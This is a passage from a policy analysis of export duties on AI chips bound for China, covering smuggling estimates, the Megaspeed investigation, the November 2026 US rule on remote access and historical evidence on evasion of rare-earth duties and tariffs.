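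The hardware delay could be far longer for a buyer who can get only older chips. The 49% trend comes largely from new generations of chips, which export rules keep from China. Epoch AI's figures for the H100 and H200 show that performance per dollar improved by just 25% between early 2023 and late 2025. At that pace, it would take more than eight years to double. The 910C rose about 22% in price during 2026 with no change in performance, so a Chinese buyer who put off a purchase in January was worse off by September. A duty causes a long delay only when the ban on newer chips holds and the buyer cannot rent those chips abroad.

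### Chips bought before the duty

A duty does not affect chips that a buyer already owns. Globaia, which reproduces data from Epoch AI, lists an estimated 213,000 H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre. They equal about 32,000 H200s by the export rules' measure of processing power, and their fast memory makes them more useful than that for inference. If Alibaba could combine them with new chips, it would need 68,000 H200s to match the computing power of the full cluster, and a 100% duty would cost it $1.8 billion instead of $2.7 billion.

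Advance notice of a duty would encourage other buyers to stockpile chips. Gupta and colleagues describe Chinese companies buying chips early whenever they expected new restrictions. At the current rate of progress, a chip that sits in a warehouse for a year loses about a third of its value, or $8,900 for an H200. A buyer who expects a 25% duty would save only $6,750 in duty by buying a year early, so waiting would be better. A 100% duty would make buying early worthwhile, because the buyer would save $27,000.

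A higher American duty would come too late to affect the 600,000 H200 chips that were in Hong Kong in November 2026, which are enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips.

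## Diverted and rented chips: Megaspeed and the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can avoid a duty on AI chips by buying smuggled ones or by using chips in another country over a network. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, offered the second option by renting out Nvidia chips housed in Southeast Asia. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls, and many suspect that some of its chips reached China. In November 2026 the US government restricted such rentals and, four days later, put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist.

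### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in March 2023. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, cites Bloomberg's finding that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 and become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The mix of chips is not public, but at the earlier estimate of $354,000 for an H200 server, $4.6 billion would buy about 13,000 servers with 104,000 chips, enough for the cluster costed in the previous section.

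Megaspeed ran data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia and rented chips to customers including Alibaba, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site. US rules allowed this. Nvidia needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's data centre abroad, but Megaspeed and its parent company, Swiftdata, are registered in Singapore. Some American politicians doubted that Megaspeed was independent of China. In October 2025 Senator Cotton's office pointed out in a letter that its chief executive, a Singaporean, lived in Shanghai.

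Megaspeed's internal records show that Alibaba was closely involved. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the recorded contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware at $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions from 2024 and 2025, so it may count the same chips more than once and is not the value of the chips Megaspeed bought. The records also include about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

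The largest known item is $3.6 billion in refundable deposits from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apex's agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity ran through 2028. A customer that pays deposits this large can finance the chips it will later rent, while the data-centre company remains their legal owner. The records also contain an $804 million order for Nvidia's GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker.

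The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirms the main steps of the US investigation into Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. American and Singaporean officials then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

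### What is alleged and denied

No one has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The US government justified the blacklisting by citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the official notice, found no reports of criminal charges. The listing also covers Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies. American firms now need a licence to sell any of the listed companies anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default.

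The suspicion of diversion has several sources. Singapore is investigating whether companies made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and then possibly elsewhere. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes two Chinese firms installing Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced another system with 72 Blackwell chips from Shanghai back to a customer in Malaysia, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). Chinese documents indicate that the system had served as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. These cases are good evidence that banned chips reached Shanghai, but a link to Alice Huang or to Malaysia does not prove that Megaspeed supplied them.

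All the companies deny wrongdoing. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The company has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips, and Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion. An inventory that accounted for each chip by serial number would settle much of the dispute, but Megaspeed has not published one.

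Accounts also differ on how the US government handled the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The joint statement describes the change as a transfer to the Justice Department and does not mention a lawyer. Whichever is right, more than two years could have passed between the start of the investigation and the blacklisting. A company evading a duty could buy billions of dollars of chips in that time.

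### How many chips smugglers move

The most widely cited estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 restricted AI chips into China in 2024. It comes from a 2025 report by CNAS, a Washington research group, and is the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from partial evidence. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* cites experts who put the number at "perhaps hundreds of thousands", without tying it to a single year.

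Senator Cotton's office cited an estimate that sellers in China sold $1 billion of restricted chips in three months of 2025. In trade records for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips through little-known suppliers, as part of much larger contracts.

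The biggest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro, the American company whose co-founder's arrest helped push up prices in China in early 2026. Prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme that used a Southeast Asian company and a "rotating cast" of brokers. Bloomberg Law's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that the company was based in Bangkok and central to Thailand's national AI effort. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro-tied execs used Thailand government entity to ship Nvidia AI GPUs* identifies the company as Obon Corp. and names Alibaba as an alleged recipient, though the evidence about Alibaba comes from unnamed sources. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to *Alibaba named in $2.5 billion Nvidia chip pipeline routed through Thailand*.

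Dividing the dollar amounts by a price per chip gives a very rough number of chips. The universities paid about $30,000 per chip, and a diverted B300 server cost about $70,000 per chip in late 2025.

| Evidence | Amount | Chips at $30,000 to $70,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| CNAS estimate for 2024 | – | 140,000 (median) |
| Sales in three months of 2025, cited by Senator Cotton's office | $1 billion | 14,000 to 33,000 |
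| Alleged Super Micro scheme | $2.5 billion | 36,000 to 83,000 |
| Shipments found by C4ADS | $13.4 million | 190 to 450 |
| University purchases found by C4ADS | $1.7 million | 56 (actual count) |

If sales had continued for a year at the rate of the $1 billion quarter, they would have totaled 57,000 to 133,000 chips, close to the CNAS median. The shipments C4ADS found are worth about half a percent as much as the alleged Super Micro scheme, so public trade records seem to capture very little of the traffic.

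The indictment also suggests that smugglers could supply a large cluster. It alleges that more than $500 million of servers moved in six weeks, or 7,000 to 17,000 chips at the same prices. At that pace, one network could deliver 100,000 chips in eight to nineteen months. But those weeks may have been unusually busy, because US rules were tightening, which gave the sellers a reason to hurry.

Prosecutions have become more common. According to the joint statement, there have been 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. The rewards are also large. Fortune (2026) describes a March 2024 message in which a New York marketing executive allegedly looked for partners to move Nvidia chips to China and called the business "lucrative".

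### Why a duty can leave less profit for smugglers than a ban

Trade economists often argue that the gap between foreign and domestic prices pays for evasion, since a wider gap can cover more brokers, longer routes and higher risks. On this view, a duty is better than a ban because it gives buyers a legal option, which limits what they will pay a smuggler.

The prices in the H200 section show how this could work. Suppose a chip costs $27,000 outside China and a mainland buyer will pay up to $67,300 for it, the price Northwestern Polytechnical University accepted. Under a ban, a smuggler could earn up to $40,300 per chip before other costs. If anyone could buy the chip legally with a 25% duty, no buyer would pay a smuggler more than $33,750, and the smuggler's margin would fall to at most $6,750.

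| Policy | Highest price a smuggler can charge | Smuggler's margin before costs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ban | $67,300 | $40,300 |
| 25% duty | $33,750 | $6,750 |
| 100% duty | $54,000 | $27,000 |
| 149% duty or more | $67,300 | $40,300 |

The advantage over a ban therefore shrinks as the duty rises, and disappears at about 149%. This is a serious problem for a duty meant as a deterrent, because the rates that might stop a large cluster also make smuggling most profitable.

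The calculation also assumes that buyers can get as many taxed chips as they want. In 2026 they could not, because the Chinese government approved so few imports. The high resale prices on the mainland therefore do not show that 25% was too low to reduce smuggling. A higher duty would have raised the price of legal chips without adding to their supply. More import permits would have narrowed the gap.

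A duty on older chips also leaves the ban on newer ones in place. Smugglers could still sell Blackwell chips at the high prices the ban creates, unless enough buyers settled for taxed H200s.

### When a duty creates a new product for smugglers

Smuggling even a legal chip becomes worthwhile once the duty on it exceeds the smuggler's costs plus compensation for the risk. The premium on Nvidia's banned B300 servers in China is a rough guide to that threshold. At the prices in the previous section, a server cost 82%, or $450,000, more in China than in the United States in April 2026. If the American price was the same in late 2025, the premium then was only 4%, or $20,000.

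Smuggling an H200 might add the same percentage to its price, since brokers and financiers often charge a share of the value. It might instead add the same dollar amount, since a server with older chips is just as bulky and as illegal to move.

| B300 premium used | Added cost per H200 | Duty above which smuggling is cheaper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Late 2025, same percentage | $980 | 4% |
| Late 2025, same dollars per chip | $2,500 | 9% |
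| April 2026, same percentage | $22,100 | 82% |
| April 2026, same dollars per chip | $56,250 | 208% |

At the late 2025 premium for smuggled chips, smuggling would have been cheaper than paying even the current 25% duty. At the April premium, paying a 25% duty would be cheaper than smuggling, but paying a 100% duty might not be. If the premium is 82%, a smuggled H200 costs $49,100 and one taxed at 100% costs $54,000, so a company evading the duty on 100,000 chips would save about $490 million.

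These thresholds are probably too high. The premium on a banned chip includes the smuggler's profit as well as the costs, and a smuggler who faced competition from legal chips would accept a smaller profit. If half of the April premium was profit, an H200 smuggler could break even at a duty of 41%.

Officials can raise the smuggler's costs by seizing chips. As with the prepaid H200s, losing one chip in five adds as much to the cost of the rest as a 25% duty. If seizures are the smuggler's only cost, a duty of *t* is worth paying only if officers seize at least *t* ÷ (1 + *t*) of smuggled chips. That share is half at a duty of 100% and four fifths at 400%. The threat of prison reduces the share they need to seize, possibly by a lot, but the few shipments visible in public records suggest that officers are far from seizing half.

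A duty would also make smuggled chips harder to recognise. While the H200 was banned, an inspector who found one in a Chinese data centre knew that someone had probably broken the rules. If the chip is legal after payment, the inspector has to find out whether the duty was paid on it. A buyer could mix 80,000 untaxed chips with 20,000 taxed ones. The exporting government could prevent this by matching serial numbers to duty payments, but only if it could check chips after they arrived in China.

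Many buyers, however, would pay extra to stay legal. Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's normal support, and Senator Cotton's office described a "cottage industry" in China that services them. A large company with business in the United States also risks blacklisting, as Alibaba's unit found. A state laboratory already on a blacklist has much less to lose.

### Why renting abroad escapes the duty

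A duty on chips shipped to China does not apply to chips that Chinese developers rent offshore. If Nvidia or a server maker sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, no duty is due. A Chinese developer can then send its data and programs to the data centre over the internet, train a model there and download the result.

The trained model is small compared with the hardware used to train it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a single hard drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in less than half an hour, leaving customs officers no goods to inspect or value. The training data may be larger, but a developer can copy it to the foreign data centre in advance or collect it there.

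Rental is also less risky than smuggling. Before November 2026 it was generally legal, the chips kept their normal support, and a developer could rent Blackwell chips it was not allowed to import. Renting them could cost less than running untaxed H200s in China, according to the break-even estimates in the previous section.

There is no public estimate of the total computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security did not give one when it announced its new rule. The New York Times describes "vast data centers" in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies have built in a legal grey area.

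Megaspeed's records suggest that the amount is large. Alibaba's unit paid $3.6 billion in deposits, which is more than either the $2.7 billion price of 100,000 H200s or the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to all of China in the quarter to October 2026. The comparison is imperfect, because a refundable deposit is not a purchase and the deposits may cover two years. Still, one customer's dealings with one foreign supplier were comparable in size to the entire taxed trade that quarter.

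### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule

The US government responded by extending its controls from data centre owners to their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds two licence requirements for advanced AI chips.

One licence requirement covers chips for any overseas data centre, wherever it is, that will give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. It also covers access by companies headquartered in Macau and in other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, and by subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will serve such customers above the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, and officials decide applications case by case. It takes 214 B300s, or about three racks of 72 Blackwell chips, to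 reach the threshold.

The other requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep bringing chips to Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese customers, so the American company would still need a licence to rent them a large cluster.

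Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who their customers are, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control. A Singapore company that rents chips for a Chinese parent should therefore count as Chinese. The rule also covers later changes in who uses the chips. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and starts renting them to Alibaba a year later, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule still applies if a company builds the American chips into a foreign product. In other cases, doing so can take goods outside US controls if the American share is small enough.

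Both requirements would have been obstacles to Megaspeed's business, because it put chips in Malaysia and rented them to Alibaba. The blacklisting added a third, and has also affected other companies. In early December DayOne, a data-centre operator, cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

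The rule still leaves gaps because it does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users. Exempt companies must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions, but they could use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

The threshold applies separately to unlinked sites, so a Chinese developer could also try to rent just under 760 H200s at each of about 132 data centres, or 100,000 in total. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because linking the sites would trigger the licence requirement. It would work better for running finished models or generating synthetic data, which each site can do independently.

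Enforcement is weakest for chips that are already abroad. A data centre that was serving Chinese customers before the rule must get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a strong threat to a company that plans to keep buying Nvidia's chips, but a much weaker one to a company that already has all it needs. Morrison Foerster also says that some of the Bureau's statements about whether past rentals were legal are contestable.

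### When the rule took effect

Reports differ on when the rule took effect. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 16, says that it took effect immediately. The official text makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, scheduled for November 19, and Morrison Foerster confirms that it was published that day. The confusion probably arose because the Bureau of Industry and Security had announced the rule on November 15 in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

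| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 15, 2026 | Date on the press release |
| November 16, 2026 | Bureau files the rule for public inspection |
| November 19, 2026 | Publication; the rule takes effect |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | End of the 90 days for data centres already serving covered customers |

Reports also disagree about who gets the 90 days. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, writes that the period applies to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. In the official text, it applies to data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing to the covered companies. It does not apply to new shipments, although Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day allowance for some goods already in transit.

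### Bills and proposals on remote access

The November rule controls the chips that make remote access possible. A bill that Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025 would extend US export controls to remote access itself, and the House has passed it. Such a law could give the government clearer authority over existing data centres, where the chips have already been exported.

Senate bills would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and would require the Commerce Department to track chips for signs of diversion. In a letter of November 12, senators also asked the department to address American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The November rule covers overseas data centres, so it does not address what such a subsidiary may do with chips inside the United States.

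On November 20, President Trump said "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised large penalties. He gave no details and had not briefed officials. Taken literally, this would be far broader than the rule published the day before, which still allows data centres abroad under licence and exempts American companies in the five countries from one of its requirements.

### What a duty on rented chips would require

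A duty that covers rented chips would have to depend on who uses them instead of where they go. The simplest version would charge for each hour of use by a Chinese customer. At the cloud firm's costs in the previous section, a charge of 74 cents per hour for an H200 would have the same effect as a 100% duty. For a B300, which does the work of 1.67 to 2.4 H200s, the equivalent charge would be $1.24 to $1.78 per hour. On a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H200s, the charge would raise about $650 million a year.

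It is much less clear who would collect it. The United States can tax American cloud companies, but a Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Chinese developer would not normally owe American tax. The US government could make payment a condition of the data centre's chip licence, but this would conflict with the ban on licence fees. If it taxed only American cloud companies, Chinese customers could switch to non-American ones.

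A second option is to collect the duty when the chips are first exported. As with the H200, the US government could require chips for data centres with Chinese customers to pass through the United States, and charge an import duty there. But many data centre owners do not know who their customers will be in three years. An owner could import chips for local use in good faith, without owing the duty, and later rent them to a Chinese company. The government would then have to collect the duty from a foreign company on equipment that company had owned for years.

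The government could avoid that problem by charging the duty on all AI chips sold abroad and refunding it to owners who prove they have no large Chinese customers. This would put the burden of proof on the owner, who has the information, but it would be expensive even for owners who qualify for the refund. A European company buying $1 billion of chips under a 100% duty would have to pay another $1 billion up front. If its cost of capital was 10%, waiting a year for the refund would cost $100 million.

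All three versions would need the customer records that the November rule already requires. The government could also use those records to charge nothing for small rentals and a high rate above 12,000,000 TPP, which a duty at the border cannot do. Small Chinese firms could keep renting at normal prices while a developer of a large model paid more. The charge would still depend on data centres identifying their customers honestly, and a developer with enough money could pay it.

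## How duties were evaded in other trades: rare earths and goods sent through Hong Kong

No government has yet charged a high duty on exports of AI chips, so evidence on how traders would avoid one must come from other goods. China taxed exports of rare earths at up to 25%, and by 2011 its export records were missing more than half of the rare earths that foreign customs offices recorded as arriving from China. Research on goods entering China from Hong Kong found that evasion rises with the tax rate, and that traders often evade by misdescribing goods to customs rather than hiding them.

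### China's export duties on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, batteries, lamps and catalysts. China produced more than 90% of the world's output in 2011, so foreign buyers had few alternatives, much like buyers of advanced AI chips today. According to 王 (2012), a Chinese rare-earth specialist, the government encouraged exports from 1985 to 2003 by refunding tax on them. It then reduced or withdrew the refunds and raised export duties to keep the metals in the country.

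By 2012 China charged export duties of 15% or 25% on most rare-earth products, according to *China* (2014), a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel report. The rate could differ between compounds of the same metal, such as terbium carbonate (25%) and terbium fluoride (15%). China also limited exports with quotas, which it cut by 37% in 2010.

The Chinese government said the duties would reduce pollution. The panel accepted that rare-earth mining had done grave environmental harm, but it did not accept that the duties addressed this harm, because they raised the price only for foreign buyers. It relied on the economist Gene Grossman, who explained that an export tax raises the price abroad and lowers it at home, so domestic buyers use more. Without a quota, a 25% duty would hold the foreign price about 25% above the Chinese one. Chinese policy documents also described the duties as a way to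 favour exports of processed goods. Most finished products containing rare earths paid no duty, so a foreign company could legally avoid the duty by buying lamps or small motors made in China instead of the raw material. Renting computing abroad gives Chinese developers a similar way around a duty on chips.

The United States opened the WTO dispute, known as DS431, in March 2012, and the European Union and Japan brought parallel cases. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to abolish export taxes on all but 84 listed products, and none of the 82 products in the dispute was on the list. China did not deny the breach but argued that the duties were necessary to protect health. A WTO panel rejected this defence in March 2014. China lost its appeal that August, and the decision was final, as the South China Morning Post reported. China abolished the duties and quotas in 2015.

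The case does little to settle whether the United States could tax chip exports, because China's promise was in its own terms of membership and WTO rules do not generally forbid export duties. A duty only on chips bound for one country would raise a separate question of discrimination, since China charged the same rates for every destination.

### Exports missing from Chinese records

Rare earths that leave China illegally can still enter Japan or South Korea legally, so customs offices there record them. The difference between foreign import records and Chinese export records is therefore a rough measure of smuggling.

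In *Situation and Policies of China's Rare Earth Industry* (2012), China's State Council Information Office published this comparison covering several years. The English text ambiguously puts the 2011 figure at "1.2-fold over" the Chinese one, but the Chinese wording is clearer. In *中国稀土资源过度开发 价格严重背离价值*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 张 and 王 state that foreign customs offices recorded 120% more than China did.

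| Year | Total exports for every 100 tons in Chinese records | Share missing from Chinese records |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2006 | 135 | 26% |
| 2007 | 159 | 37% |
| 2008 | 136 | 26% |
| 2011 | 220 | 55% |
| 2014 (industry estimate) | 243 | 59% |

The 2014 row comes from China Economic Review's *Rare earths still plentiful despite crackdown on smuggling operations*, which cites an estimate that smugglers moved 40,000 tons while official exports were 28,000 tons. Montgomery, in Rare Earth Investing News, quotes an official of the Chinese Society of Rare Earths who put smuggling at 30,000 to 40,000 tons a year. For 2011, official exports of 18,600 tons imply about 22,000 tons were missing. These figures are inexact because countries may classify the same product differently and a shipment can leave in one year and arrive in the next.

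The importing countries had little reason to help China enforce its rules. A Japanese official told Montgomery that Japan would be "even more worried" if it received only what the Chinese quotas allowed.

### How much of the smuggling the duties caused

Chen Jianxin, a senior Chinese customs official, blamed rare earth smuggling on strong foreign demand and high duties, according to *Smuggling blights rare earths industry* (Zhang and Wang, 2012) in China Daily. The quota figures partly support this. Legal exports filled only 61% of the quota in 2011, according to the American Ceramic Society's summary of that article, also titled *Smuggling blights rare earths industry*. They fell by more than 40% in the first half of 2012, and *China's rare earth exports plunge by over 40%* (2012) projected that the year's total might be less than a third of the quota. If exporters left much of the quota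 unused, a shortage of quota cannot have been the only reason to smuggle.

Legal exporters faced burdens besides the duty. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum* also lists minimum export prices and licensing requirements among the American complaints. A company without a licence or its own share of the quota could not export legally even when the national quota had room. Legal exporters also lost tax refunds.

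The timing does not show whether the duties or the quotas drove the increase in smuggling either. The missing share roughly doubled between 2008 and 2011, but China cut the quota in 2010 and raised some of the duties for 2011. The export price of neodymium oxide, used in magnets, also rose from about $25 per kilogram in early 2010 to $340 in July 2011. At the 2012 rate of 15%, the duty would have risen from about $4 per kilogram to about $50. The quota cut was one cause of the higher price, so it helped increase the duty a smuggler could avoid on each kilogram, even where the rate had not changed.

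China Economic Review reported in 2015 that the authorities were still struggling to break up the smuggling networks, despite the abolition of both measures. China still capped production, and mines that exceeded their caps needed an illegal outlet, so some of the smuggling had nothing to do with the duties. The rare-earth case shows that evasion can be very large under a moderate duty combined with other restrictions, but it gives no estimate of how much evasion each percentage point of duty causes.

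China's later export controls on minerals had a clearer effect on legal trade. The Swedish National China Centre's *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) found large temporary falls in exports of every mineral it examined. For several, it also found lasting falls and sharp price increases. These controls could stop all shipments to a particular country, which the earlier duties did not do.

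### Missing imports between Hong Kong and China

Economists have studied the effect of tax rates more precisely with import taxes. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared what Hong Kong recorded as exports to mainland China in 1998 with what the mainland recorded as imports from Hong Kong. Their main sample had 1,663 narrowly defined products. For each one they calculated an evasion gap:

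gap = ln(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − ln(imports recorded by China).

They then tested whether the gap was larger for products with higher combined tariff and value-added tax rates. It was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of tax.

If Chinese customs records $80 million of imports of a product taxed at 30%, the tax raises $24 million. If the rate rises to 40% and true imports do not change, the average estimate implies that recorded imports fall to about $60 million, so the tax still raises only about $24 million. Fisman and Wei calculated that raising rates above about 33% would reduce revenue, and the average rate in their data was 36%.

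There was little sign of the effect at low rates, but it was strong above the median rate of 34% and weaker again at the highest rates. One explanation is that evasion takes a fixed amount of effort, such as finding a corrupt official, which is not worthwhile to avoid a small tax. China's penalties did not prevent evasion, even though courts had some importers and customs officials executed.

Importers appear to have evaded the tax by declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes. Fisman and Wei found that the gap for a product was larger when closely related products were taxed less. If traders had hidden goods from customs entirely, the missing quantity should have risen with the tax rate, as the missing value did, but the study found no such rise in the total missing quantity of similar products. It found weaker evidence that importers also understated the price per unit.

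Furniture data show how to tell the two apart. In 1996, tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the evasion gap was 64% higher for the products with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. After China introduced uniform furniture rates in 1997, that 64% difference fell to about 3%. Importers had much less to gain from a false label once all labels carried the same rate.

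The data behind these estimates were noisy because Chinese customs sometimes recorded goods from Taiwan or elsewhere as Hong Kong exports, and tax rates explained only a small part of the variation between products. But the effect also appeared when Fisman and Wei compared changes in tax rates with changes in the gaps between 1997 and 1998. It disappeared for goods that were fully exempt from tariffs, as expected if evasion was the cause.

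### Trade through middlemen

Traders can also send goods through an entrepôt, a port that imports goods and ships them on to other countries. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2008) examined exports from 29 countries to China between 1996 and 2001, about 23% of which went through Hong Kong. China charged the same tariff whether goods arrived directly or through Hong Kong, so the detour offered no legal tax saving.

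They found that products with higher tariffs were nevertheless more likely to be sent through Hong Kong. Each additional percentage point of tariff raised the share sent that way by 0.29 points, their largest main estimate. At the average tariff of 19%, that is 5.5 points, or almost a quarter of the indirect trade. When they followed the same products over time, the effect was between 0.11 and 0.17 points, which would mean that evasion accounted for only about 9% to 14% of the indirect trade.

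Middlemen in Hong Kong could get goods into China without paying the full tariff. Fisman and colleagues cite a 1997 US Department of Agriculture report that put the price of moving a container of fresh fruit through "unofficial channels" at $4,000 to $6,000, usually much less than the official cost. *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, an earlier version of their research, found no link between tariffs and trade through Singapore, where there was less scope for evasion. The middlemen's skills therefore seem to have mattered more than sending goods through a third port.

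### Evidence on export taxes and newer estimates

*Illegal trade in natural resources* (Vézina, 2015) used the same method to study export taxes and bans, looking for minerals, metals and wood products that importers recorded but exporters did not. Exports were more likely to be missing if they faced a tax or a ban, and the relationship was stronger in countries with more corruption. This evidence is closer to the case of a chip duty than the Hong Kong research is, though raw materials are much harder to trace than chips.

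The best recent numerical estimate is again for import duties. Bressan and Mattos (2023), in *Nontariff Barriers and the Elasticity of Customs Duties Evasion*, studied a tariff reform using administrative records on all importers in Brazil. They found that each percentage point of tariff increased evasion by 1.98% by value and 0.97% by quantity, which suggests that about half of the evasion came from understating prices. Nontariff barriers, such as licences and inspections, reduced the effect on value by up to 0.76 points, to about 1.22%.

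The table below applies these estimates to chips, showing the average duty importers would pay after evasion as a share of the chips' true value. If evasion rises by *b*% per point, the average is *t* × e^(−*bt*), where *t* is the official rate as a decimal. The calculation assumes no evasion at a zero rate.

| Official duty | Fisman and Wei: 2.93% per point | Bressan and Mattos: 1.98% | Bressan and Mattos with nontariff barriers: 1.22% |
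|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| 50% | 12% | 19% | 27% |
| 100% | 5% | 14% | 30% |

On these figures, no official rate would raise the average payment much above 30%. The last row is speculative, because three quarters of the products in the Hong Kong data had tax rates of 42% or less, and the effect weakened at high rates. The averages also combine buyers who pay in full with buyers who pay nothing. But the table shows why a government cannot assume that doubling a duty doubles its effect on the price of a cluster.

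### Which differences help the tax collector

Chips are easier to count than rare earths. The State Council Information Office described mines in southern China as so scattered and remote that monitoring them was difficult and costly, and illegal output could avoid official records from the start. TSMC makes every H200, so a government could find out how many exist before any leave the factory.

A chip also keeps its serial number, while rare-earth oxide from an illegal mine looks like legal oxide once a trader has mixed the two. Chalendard, Clement, Fernandes and their co-authors (2023) used a similar identifier, container numbers, to match individual French exports with imports into Madagascar, and found that discrepancies were common but small. Serial numbers would allow the same comparison for each chip if the buyer or the buyer's country reported them.

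False labels should also be harder to use for chips than for rare earths. Telling terbium carbonate from terbium fluoride takes a chemical analysis, but a technician can measure an H200's speed by running a test program. The current American rule includes a laboratory test that does this for licensed exports. The furniture case suggests also charging the same rate per unit of computing performance on every AI chip, because a duty confined to the H200's narrow performance band gives traders a reason to declare H200s as chips just outside that band.

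Undervaluation is a bigger problem with chips than with rare earths. Customs officers can compare a declared price for neodymium oxide with the market price, but they may find no comparable independent sale for an H200 that one Nvidia company sells to another.

### Which differences help the evader

Chips are much more attractive to smugglers than rare earths because they are worth far more per kilogram. Montgomery reports that police arrested seven people over 4,000 tonnes of smuggled rare earths worth about $16 million, or $4 per kilogram. If an eight-chip H200 server weighs about 130 kilograms, the earlier price estimate of $354,000 is roughly $2,700 per kilogram. The same $16 million would buy about 45 servers, which would weigh six tonnes in total and fit on one large truck. At a duty of 100% on the chips alone, a smuggler would save about $1,660 per kilogram, so freight would be a trivial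 part of the cost.

A chip duty aimed at China would also encourage traders to lie about the destination. China's rare-earth duties applied to exports to any country, so naming a false destination saved nothing. If a duty covers only chips bound for China, an exporter can declare a buyer in Malaysia and pay no duty on export. The declaration may even be true until the buyer resells the chips. The older research on Singapore offers little reassurance, because those traders still had to evade a tariff on entry to China. An exporter evading an American duty has to deceive American officials about where the chips will end up, and can choose the third country with the weakest checks.

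Customs records would also be less useful for measuring chip smuggling than for rare earths. Japanese importers could declare smuggled rare earths openly, but the Chinese government restricted H200 imports in 2026, so a smuggler had reason to hide the chips from Chinese customs as well. Both countries' records could then match even if large numbers of chips crossed the border.

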